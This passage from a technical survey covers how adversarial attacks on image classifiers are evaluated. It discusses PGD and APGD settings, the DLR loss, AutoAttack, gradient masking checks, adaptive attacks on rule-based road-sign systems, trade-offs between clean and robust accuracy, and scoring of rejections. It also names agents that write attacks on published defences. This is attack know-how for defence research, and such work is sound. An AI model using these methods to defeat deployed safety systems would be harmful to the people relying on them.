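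For defences meant to work generally, Carlini and colleagues suggest rotating and shifting the image, applying common corruptions, and adding increasingly strong random noise. Rotation suits this comparison well because the attacker can try many angles and shifts without gradients, so the search works as well against a logic program as against a network. Neither model may train on the new attack, and for the same reason nobody should write the rules after seeing it.

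The result on an unseen attack belongs in its own column. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as breaking a defence only if it stays within the threat model that the defence claims, so an L-infinity model that fails on rotated images does not count as broken. But someone choosing between two defences will still want to know about that failure. One unseen attack is also weak evidence of general robustness. A review, *Auto-ART* (2026), describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The models' worst-case robustness across attacks was below random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved.

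### Matching the strength of the attack

Two attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in how well they search for adversarial examples. PGD has four settings: the number of steps, the step size, the number of random restarts and the loss. Using the same settings on both models does not make the attacks equally strong, because twenty steps may be enough against one model and too few against the other.

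A better rule is to increase the attack's effort until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues advise checking this by doubling the number of steps. They estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally need 100 to 1,000 steps of one level each, though they cite a case that took a million. They also recommend at least ten random starting points. Hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so limiting the attacks on both models to the same small number has no benefit.

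The step size is harder to choose by hand. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD with a fixed step soon stops making progress, often before it reaches the best attack. Their version, APGD, starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best image found if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled.

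The choice of loss can matter even more. A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the logits are 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for two others. The correct class gets a probability of 0.87, and the cross-entropy loss has a useful gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the network's decisions unchanged, but the wrong classes now have probabilities of about e⁻²⁰⁰ and e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which round to zero in single precision. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move the input.

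Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), cancels out the scale:

$$\text{DLR loss} = \frac{w - c}{t_1 - t_3}$$

Here c is the logit of the correct class, w is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and t₁ and t₃ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. In the example, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The loss turns positive when the answer becomes wrong. One published CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under APGD with a targeted form of DLR.

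Experiments in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) show how completely this can reverse a comparison. The paper fine-tunes classifiers with ConjMask, a method that finds the pixels where the image and the loss gradient are most strongly linked and partly replaces them with random values during training. ConjMask uses no domain rules or adversarial training. The table gives the percent accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

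| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| TRADES | 74.57 | 44.14 | 43.92 | 42.27 |
| ConjMask | 85.27 | 77.55 | 77.02 | 1.28 |
| ConjMask + LogitReg | 87.64 | 62.71 | 36.92 | 43.29 |

A researcher who ran only the two cross-entropy attacks would conclude that ConjMask beats TRADES by 33 points and is also more accurate on clean images. Under the DLR attack, ConjMask is 41 points behind. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, it fell from 68.28% to 0.20%. Zhang and colleagues describe the robustness as specific to one attack objective and do not present ConjMask as a general defence. Even if the finished model contains no mechanism for hiding gradients, as they say, the cross-entropy attacks missed nearly all the images within the budget that fool it.

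The last row adds a term that keeps predictions consistent and LogitReg, which penalises widely spread logits. Zhang and colleagues compare this model's 43.29% under DLR with the 42.27% of TRADES. It is fairer to compare each model's lowest score, which is 36.92% for this model and 42.27% for TRADES. PGD and APGD maximise the same loss here, but their results in this row differ by 26 points because APGD uses better step sizes.

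### Scoring each image by its worst attack

Since any single attack can fail badly on a particular model, AutoAttack combines four. Croce and Hein chose them to fail in different ways:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, aiming for any wrong class.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
- FAB, the search for the smallest successful change, with the same nine targets.
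- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three takes 100 steps. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks.

This way of scoring can give a much lower number than any of the attacks alone. Suppose that, out of 100 test images, the model classifies 70 correctly under attack A and 65 under attack B, but only 52 under both, because A fools 13 images that B doesn't. An attacker who can run both attacks will use whichever works, so the robust accuracy is 52%. Quoting the lower of the two scores, 65%, would overstate it by 13 points. The same two scores are compatible with any robust accuracy from 35% to 65%, so researchers have to record the outcome of each attack on every image.

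The gap between the strongest single attack and all the attacks combined is often small. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.28% accuracy under the strongest of four attacks and 44.04% under all four together. Another CIFAR-10 model kept 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% under the four attacks separately, and 29.35% under the combination. The gap may well be larger for rule-based systems, where an attack that targets only the main label and one that also keeps the labels consistent could succeed on quite different images.

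Worst-case scoring also rules out the conclusion that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y, which Carlini and colleagues call not useful. But the scoring is fair only if both models are tested against the whole set of attacks, because an extra attack can lower a model's score but never raise it. Trying an attacked image made for one model on the other takes almost no compute, so every attacked image should be tried on every model.

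Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten points. They still describe it as a minimal test, and it was not designed for any particular defence.

### Why a reasoning step can look robust when it is not

Gradient masking means that a model gives an attacker no useful gradient even though inputs that fool it lie within the budget. Reasoning steps are prone to it. In the earlier stop-sign example, the system scored an octagonal stop sign at 0.285 and a circular speed limit at 0.035. Suppose it outputs only the name of the winner. A tiny change to the pixels might lower the 0.285 to 0.284, but the output stays the same, so its gradient is zero. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, so it never leaves its random starting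 point. After a thousand steps it has tested only that point, and the researcher records the image as robust.

An attacker can still exploit the weakness by using the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights, which is about 2.1 here. Its gradient shows which pixels to change to lower it, and the answer flips when it passes zero. This smooth quantity only guides the attack, so the researcher should still judge success by the output of the real system.

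Athalye and colleagues sorted these gradient failures into three kinds, and a reasoning step can produce any of them. Discrete choices and searches give missing or wrong gradients, so the attacker can run the real step forwards but use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Random sampling gives noisy gradients, which the attacker can average over many samples. Long chains of repeated computation make gradients vanish or explode, but a change of variables can help. Of the nine defences Athalye and colleagues studied from a 2018 conference, seven relied on one of these effects, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on these effects.

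The formulas that turn rules into numbers can also hinder an attacker. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) explains that an "and" computed as a minimum passes a gradient to only one of the two statements it joins, and that the common fuzzy logics all have regions where the gradient vanishes. The paper is concerned with training, but an attacker who uses the defender's formula to stay consistent with the rules will meet the same gradient problems. A fair test should let the attacker express the rules in some other way.

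### Checking for masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs. Each is something that should not happen if the attack is working.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a failing attack |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | More steps should only help the attacker |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can |
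| Some images survive an attack with no budget limit | The attacker could replace the image with one of another class |
| Random changes fool the model where gradient attacks do not | A useful gradient should beat guessing |
| A larger ε brings no more success | Every change that was allowed before still is |

One of the models that Croce and Hein tested shows the second sign clearly. Each of its layers keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, a hard selection much like picking the winning explanation in a reasoning step. FAB did not fool it on any image. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 39.99%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. The paper that introduced the model had reported 52.4%.

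Passing all five checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that passes them and adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained network alone kept 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and one version with the noise kept 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 samples of the noise, that version kept only 44.50%. The noise had seemed to raise accuracy by about ten points but actually lowered it by about six. Adding a set of rules to adversarial training risks the same error.

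More recent papers also test the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025) measures the gradient's length and compares the slope it predicts with the slope measured by nudging the image slightly in random directions and recomputing the loss. Both measurements are necessary. For a hard reasoning step, the predicted and measured slopes would agree because both are zero, so only the length would reveal the problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaces the gradient with random noise. If the attack then does about as well as before, the gradient carried no information.

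Ordinary networks need checking too. In classifiers that read votes from paper ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients to rounding in models that had become completely confident, as in the example with the multiplied logits. A modified DLR loss avoided this problem; the standard formula needs a third class, and these models had only two. *Auto-ART* cites work that attributes inflated scores for TRADES, an adversarial training method, to masking caused by certain training settings, and concludes that no single procedure yet handles masking in every setting. For now, a careful comparison requires several of these checks on every model, including the one without rules.

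### Attacking the whole system

A rule-based system often has more parts than the classifier it protects, such as separate detectors for shape or colour and a step that combines their outputs. An attack on the main classifier alone barely affects the detectors, so the system can use their correct outputs to recover the right answer. This tests the system only against an attacker who ignores the detectors. A real attacker would look for one change to the input that misleads all the parts at once.

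The attack's objective also matters. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a system in which a network predicts attributes such as colour and shape, and a probability model infers the class from them. Their improved version tolerates a few wrong attributes. If any two classes differ in at least three attributes, for example, an image with one wrong attribute still counts towards its true class. Their attack maximises the errors of the attribute network rather than of the final answer, so it may use its budget to produce a combination of colour, shape and symbol that matches no class. Where two classes differ in exactly three attributes, an attack on the final answer would change two of them to match the wrong class, and the image would then count towards that class. Such an attack is possible because the final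 score consists of sums and products, which gradients can pass through. Accuracy may be much lower under this attack than under the one the paper uses.

The choice of target class matters for a similar reason. Corallo and colleagues found that the network beneath the logic still learned the backdoor trigger, so an attacker would aim for wrong answers that the rules allow. AutoAttack chooses its nine target classes by their scores on the original image, and the rules might block all nine.

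The attack's loss has to include the rules, but it is easy to include them badly. Suppose the system rejects any image with a rule violation above 0.3, and the attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the violation. One altered image has a loss of 6 and a violation of 0.9, which gives 5.1. Another has a loss of 1.5 and a violation of 0.2, which gives 1.3. The classifier gets both wrong. The first image scores higher, so the attack selects it and the system rejects it, although the second would have succeeded. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its maximum can end in a failed attack. A better loss would stop increasing with the classifier's loss once the label is wrong, and would penalise the violation only above 0.3.

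### Equal effort against every model

Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen published defences they tested, though the designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Researchers who test several models in one study may be tempted to do the same. An attack tuned to a network with rules may be poorly tuned to a network with both rules and adversarial training, which would make the combination look more robust than it is. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences said to be stronger when combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They attributed this to training attacks that were too weak to find the examples the model needed to learn from.

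The adversarially trained network also needs an attack designed for it. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model only with the attack it was trained on, because it may have learned to defeat that attack in particular. A network trained on ten-step PGD should therefore be tested with attacks that use other losses and with a gradient-free attack. Otherwise the comparison is unfair, because only the rule-based model faces an attack tailored to it.

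Attack effort has no exact measure, but gradient computations, restarts, settings tried and attack designs attempted can all be counted. The rule-aware attack of Melacci and colleagues was often weaker than a better-tuned attack that ignored the rules, which shows why these counts matter. Running an attack on the plain network with the rules switched off helps to catch faults in the attack. It should break that network almost completely, and if it can't, its failure against the rules isn't evidence that the rules add robustness.

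AI agents may make it easier to put equal effort into attacking each model. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code for a set of published defences and asked them to write working attacks. The best agent succeeded on 21% of the defences taken from real research code. That figure is out of date, since one of the main agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and models have improved enormously since. A researcher could now give the same agent the same instructions and computing budget for each model in the comparison. This would not guarantee the strongest possible attack on any of them, but it would stop the researcher's stake in which defence survives from affecting how hard each one is attacked.

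## How should lost clean accuracy and rejected inputs be counted?

Two models can be hard to rank even when they face the same attacker, because each has both a clean and a robust accuracy. Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Systems that can reject inputs are also hard to compare with ordinary classifiers, because the usual scoring counts a rejected attack as a success for the defense, and ordinary classifiers cannot reject inputs.

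### Why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy

Bunzel matched nearly every adversarially trained model on RobustBench with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture, though about half of the matches are only approximate. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 points less accurate for the L-infinity threat model and 3.5 points less accurate for L2. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

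In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that some of this loss may be unavoidable. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1, and one strong feature that equals the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the side of the correct class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with means of 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. One weak feature predicts the class barely better than a coin toss, but the average of all of them is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can swap the two means, and the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

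In this example, no classifier can reach both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. Without an attacker, an input whose strong feature is +1 but whose weak features point to −1 probably belongs to class −1, and a classifier must predict −1 on such inputs to exceed 95% clean accuracy. But an attacker can make a +1 input look exactly like this, and inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as inputs with a wrong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and at 96% it is at most 76%. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution itself.

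*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. If the strong feature was already wrong and the attacker makes the weak features agree with it, the new input is more likely to belong to the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer is making the better guess.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), who introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

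$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. With β = 1, the larger CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 11.4% and a boundary error of 39.5%. With β = 6, these errors were 15.1% and 28.3%. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points.

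This equation holds for any classifier, so it can't explain why natural error has to rise. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which it does, where a line is divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. The perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always reach the next strip, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has 50% natural accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. Photographs are probably not like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that images from different classes in standard datasets are rarely close enough together to force this trade-off, and concludes that it is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

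If an accurate and robust classifier exists, the loss of clean accuracy must come from how models learn. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute it to limited data. In their example, they fit a smooth curve to a few points on a staircase. Ordinary fitting gives a straight line that stays fairly close to the staircase everywhere. Adding shifted copies of each point at the same height forces the curve to be flat around those points. The added points are correct, but the curve now bends so much that it misses the staircase badly where data are scarce.

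On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training can help clean accuracy when there are very few images, but starts to hurt it as their number increases. Both can be right, because in a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, the gap first widens with more data and then closes when the attacker is weak.

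To reduce the loss of clean accuracy, they propose robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images and adversarial training then uses these together with the labelled ones. With 500,000 extra images, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network given the same extra images reached 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. The loss also depends on the threat model, since training on rotated and shifted images did not lower clean accuracy.

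Recent work has continued to raise clean and robust accuracy together. Huang and colleagues added diffusion features to adversarial training and, even without synthetic images, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy by 2.4 points. But by Bunzel's count, the ten most robust models on each leaderboard still average 5.9 points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100, though some of that gap comes from differences in architecture and data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

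Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable at a perturbation limit of 8/255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites scaling experiments on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. Still, comparing rules with the 2017 version of adversarial training greatly overstates how much clean accuracy adversarial training now loses.

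### Three ways to compare two scores

Researchers can limit how much clean accuracy each method may lose and then compare robust accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) does this for networks that recognise where a photograph was taken. On one network, its new form of adversarial training, ARAFT, reaches a robust score of 47.3% and loses 4.6 points on clean images. Plain adversarial training loses 9.5 points within three passes through the data. With a limit of 5 points, its best permitted model is the original network, which has no robustness. With a limit of 10 points, its robust score is 21.7%. It overtakes ARAFT only after losing 14.3 points, and eventually reaches 56.1%. Which method wins can depend on the limit, so researchers should set it before they see the results.

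A second way is to plot the whole trade-off curve by training each method at several settings. For TRADES, the setting is β. Zhang and colleagues measured these percentages on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 under twenty-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As β increases along the TRADES curve, each added point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and loses less than 2 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 2 to 5 adds 2.4 points and loses 3.5. Suppose a rule-based model scored 87% clean and 48% robust. It would be better than TRADES, which reaches only about 44.7% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. A comparison with the β = 5 model alone would not show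 this, because the rule-based model has higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than that model.

Changing a training setting can improve both clean and robust accuracy rather than trading one for the other. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varies how often clean images appear in training. Using them more often slightly raised both accuracies for a ResNet-18, but on a larger network it raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points. Testing a method at only one setting may therefore not show its best results.

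The third way is a weighted average:

$$W = (1-\pi)\,A_{\text{clean}} + \pi\,A_{\text{rob}}$$

Clean and robust accuracy can be combined in an average weighted by π, the share of inputs that are attacked. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which applies rules to road signs, uses an average of this kind as its main measure. Suppose model A has 99% clean and 60% robust accuracy, and model B has 90% and 70%. At equal weights, A scores 79.5 and B scores 80. If only one input in five is attacked, A scores 91.2 and B scores 86. B scores higher only when π exceeds 9/(9 + 10), or about 47%, because it is 9 points worse on clean inputs and 10 points better on attacked ones.

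Using equal weights therefore means assuming that half of all inputs are attacks, which is true of few real systems. But errors under attack may do more harm. If one input in a hundred is an attack, B is the better choice only if an error on an attacked input does at least 89 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one. That might be reasonable for a misread stop sign. The attack rate may also change once attackers learn which model is in use. Bunzel declines to combine the scores because any single number hides part of the trade-off. A weighted average is acceptable if the two scores appear beside it, so that readers can apply their own π.

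### What a rejection is worth

*GAT* (2019) states the same scoring convention that Melacci and colleagues used, in which a rejection counts as an error on a clean input and a success on an attacked one. Under this convention, even a useless detector can raise robust accuracy. If a model with 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy rejects one input in ten at random, its clean accuracy falls to 81%, but its robust accuracy rises to 64% because it rejects a tenth of the attacks that would have succeeded.

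Whether rejecting an input counts as a successful defense depends on what happens next. If a person takes over, the attack has probably failed. But if a car rejects the image of a stop sign and keeps driving, an attacker who wanted it to miss the sign has succeeded.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) scores rejections according to how much the image was changed, since a system that rejects almost untouched images is not much use. It compares the same adversarially trained models with and without rejection and finds that their ranking depends on the scoring rule. When rejections of fairly large changes also counted as errors, the models without rejection did better against the attacks considered. When those rejections were allowed, the models with rejection always did better.

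In a fair comparison, every system that can reject inputs should have the same false-rejection rate, which is the share of clean inputs it rejects. If the rule-based system rejects 10% of clean images and a rival rejects 2%, the rival's threshold should be adjusted until it also rejects 10%.

Second, the adversarially trained model should be allowed to reject inputs too. *ATRO* (2020) builds this option into adversarial training. A simpler version rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold. The attacker must then try to get past that threshold, just as with the rules. If this closes the gap between the two methods, the rule-based system's lead came mostly from being able to reject inputs, and the rules themselves added little.

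### Turning a detection claim into a classification claim

Results for detectors are hard to judge because detectors have no established benchmark like RobustBench. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) found a way to compare them with ordinary classifiers. He counts a detector as robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and, for every change within ε, either rejects the changed image or still classifies it correctly. He proved that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects, is at least as accurate on clean images, and is at least as robust at ε/2.

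Suppose a detector is robust to changes of up to 8 levels (8/255) and an attacker changes an image by up to 4. The new classifier runs the detector and returns its label if it accepts the image. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within another 4 levels for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search must succeed because the original clean image is within range. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, and the detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the label is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect two errors can correct one.

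Nobody can carry out this search exactly for a deep network, so the classifier may be impossible to run in practice. Tramèr argues that its existence would still be surprising, because the construction needs no additional training data and, as far as anyone knew, robust classifiers were limited by data rather than computing power. This argument rests on plausibility, since nobody has proved that unlimited computation at test time could not help.

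The result lets researchers check surprising claims about detection against known classifiers. For example, Miller and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known model had 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of their designers had not tested adaptive attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors. Some of the claims would still be remarkable today. Ma and Liu's detector implies a classifier with 96% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, while the best CIFAR-10 model of Huang and colleagues reaches 91.74%.

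When a paper reports only separate error rates, as many do, subtracting the clean error, the false-rejection rate and the share of missed attacks from 100% still gives a lower bound on robust accuracy with detection. For example, if these rates are 5%, 20% and 19%, robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%.

The theorem also means that rejection can't avoid the trade-off in Tsipras's example. A detector with 99% clean accuracy still has at most 19% accuracy under attack, although the attacker needs twice the budget. The proof requires a true distance, in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Stickers and other patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, which does not meet this condition, so the check does not apply to them.

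### Multi-Shield: adding a check to adversarially trained models

*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) tested a rejection method, Multi-Shield, on networks that were already adversarially trained. Multi-Shield adds CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP compares the image with a phrase for each class, such as "Picture of a dog", and picks the best match. If CLIP and the main classifier pick the same class, Multi-Shield gives that answer. Otherwise, it rejects the image. The domain knowledge comes from CLIP's training rather than from hand-written rules.

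The table gives averages in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255, with rejected attacks counted as successes. The adaptive attack is designed to make both models predict the same wrong class.

| Classifiers | Clean, alone | Clean, with check | Robust, alone | With check, attack ignores it | With check, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one ordinary | 94.8 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 20.4 |
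| CIFAR-10, five adversarially trained | 88.8 | 87.0 | 59.4 | 91.6 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet, four adversarially trained | 73.9 | 66.2 | 21.6 | 88.5 | 27.3 |

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the check seems to add 32 points when the attacker ignores it, but only 3.3 when the attacker takes it into account. On ImageNet, it adds 5.7 points under the adaptive attack and lowers clean accuracy by 7.7 points. (The paper's text gives about 5 and 6.) The robust scores on ImageNet are low partly because the attack budget of 8/255 is twice the usual one for that dataset.

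Tramèr's check would have cast doubt on the larger gains. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the system fails on 7.3% of clean images and misses 8.2% of attacks not designed to evade it. If those attacks were the worst possible, the system would have at least 84.5% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, which would imply that a classifier with 84.5% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best adversarially trained model in Tramèr's paper had about 79% at that budget, and neither this network nor CLIP was adversarially trained. The adaptive attack reduced the system's score to 20.4%.

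On the adversarially trained networks, the remaining gain of 3.3 points in robust accuracy is modest given the loss of 1.8 points in clean accuracy. The check raises a weighted average of the two only if more than about 35% of inputs are attacks, or 57% on ImageNet. Raising β from 1 to 2 in the TRADES table above has almost the same effect, adding 3.5 points of robust accuracy and losing 1.8 points of clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because the TRADES figures come from a different network and a weaker attack, but it shows why a method like Multi-Shield should be compared with the whole trade-off curve. The check can only replace answers with rejections, so it cannot raise robust accuracy if rejections count as failures.

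Villani and colleagues compared Multi-Shield with other rejection methods at roughly equal clean accuracy, including Neural Rejection, which Melacci and colleagues had also used. On one adversarially trained network, Multi-Shield scored 58.9% under the adaptive attack and Neural Rejection scored 49.3%. On another, they scored nearly the same, at 66.9% and 66.3%. CLIP is probably the weak point, since each CLIP model they used falls to 0% when attacked alone. Villani and colleagues suggest extending adversarial training to CLIP.

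## Which did better on road signs, and what happened when they were stacked?

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, by Gürel, Qi and colleagues, compares a network with neither method, with rules, with adversarial training, and with both on the same road signs. At equal budgets, adversarial training was usually a little more robust than rules, but rules kept far more clean accuracy. The combination was more robust than either alone. However, the main attacks targeted the whole adversarially trained network but only one part of the rule-based system, so the comparison probably favors the rules.

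### How the system works

The rule-based system, KEMLP, recognises 12 types of sign from GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German road signs. The images are 32 × 32 pixels, with 14,880 for training and 3,888 for testing. A small image classifier, the main network, picks one of the 12 signs. Eighteen detectors run alongside it, looking for the shape and colour of the border and for contents such as an arrow or the digits 20, 50 or 120.

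Each detector receives only part of the photograph. GrabCut, an older algorithm that uses no neural network, first separates the sign from its background. For a border detector, the system then keeps only the border pixels, and a small network checks whether they form a particular shape, such as an octagon. For a content detector, the system keeps only the middle of the sign and traces the edges, and a network then checks for the arrow or the digits.

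Each sign has one rule about a necessary feature and one about a sufficient feature. For a stop sign, the octagon is both necessary and sufficient. Six of the 12 signs have a border that no other sign shares, so the border provides both rules. The other six, including the three speed limits, need a sufficient rule based on their content. For example, if a sign shows the digits 120, it is the 120 limit.

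Gürel and colleagues trained each detector to suit its role. A detector for a sufficient feature should rarely report the feature when it is absent, even if it misses many real instances. A detector for a necessary feature should rarely miss the feature, even if it gives some false alarms.

A factor graph, a probability model made of small terms called factors, combines all the outputs. Each factor links the final answer to the output of one network. For a single sign, such as the stop sign, the model reduces to a sum:

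$$\log\frac{P(\text{stop})}{P(\text{not stop})} = b + w_*(2s_*-1) + \sum_i w_i s_i - \sum_j w_j(1-s_j)$$

Here s∗ is 1 if the main network answers "stop sign" and 0 otherwise. Each sᵢ is the output of a detector for a sufficient feature, and each sⱼ is the output of a detector for a necessary one. The w's are weights and b is a constant. The main network moves the sum up or down by w∗. A sufficient feature raises the sum when its detector finds it and has no effect otherwise. A necessary feature lowers the sum when its detector doesn't find it.

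Suppose b is 0, w∗ is 1.5 and the two octagon detectors each have a weight of 2. An attack makes the main network miss a stop sign, but both detectors still find the octagon. The sum is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, which gives "stop sign" a probability of 62%, so the rules correct the error. If the attack also makes either detector miss the octagon, the sum is −1.5 and the probability falls to 18%. With these weights, the attacker needs to fool the main network and only one detector.

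The system learns the weights that give the correct answers on the training images the highest probability. The main network is almost always right on clean images, so training on them alone would give it nearly all the weight and make the detectors useless. Gürel and colleagues therefore flipped the main network's output at random in some of the training examples. They call the share of flipped examples the adversarial ratio. At a ratio of 0.8, the main network is usually wrong during training, so the system learns to rely heavily on the detectors.

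They tried 11 ratios from 0 to 1 and reported results at the best ratio for each type of test: 0.8 for white-box attacks, 0.4 for stickers on stop signs, and 0.2 for black-box attacks and corruptions. A real defender has to choose one ratio without knowing which attack is coming. With the ratio fixed at 0.5, they still found consistent gains across 46 attacks and corruptions, so picking the best ratio for each test does not explain the whole effect.

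### Does accuracy approach 100% as detectors are added?

Gürel and colleagues state that under certain conditions it does. Each detector can push the answer in only one direction. Let t be the chance that it pushes when it should, f the chance that it pushes when it shouldn't, and n the number of detectors of each kind. If t is greater than f, their lower bound is

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - e^{-2n(t-f)^2}$$

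which approaches 1 as n grows. This "accuracy" is the weighted average of clean and robust accuracy. The result assumes that the main network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one. It also assumes that all detectors have the same t and f, that an attack does not change these rates, and that the detectors err independently of one another once the true class is fixed.

The constant in the exponent is too large. The proof applies an inequality for sums of independent terms as if there were n terms, but there are 2n, one for each detector. The exponent should be −n(t − f)². The correction does not change the limit, but it doubles the number of detectors needed for a given guarantee. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the corrected bound is 22% for one detector of each kind, 92% for ten and 99% for twenty.

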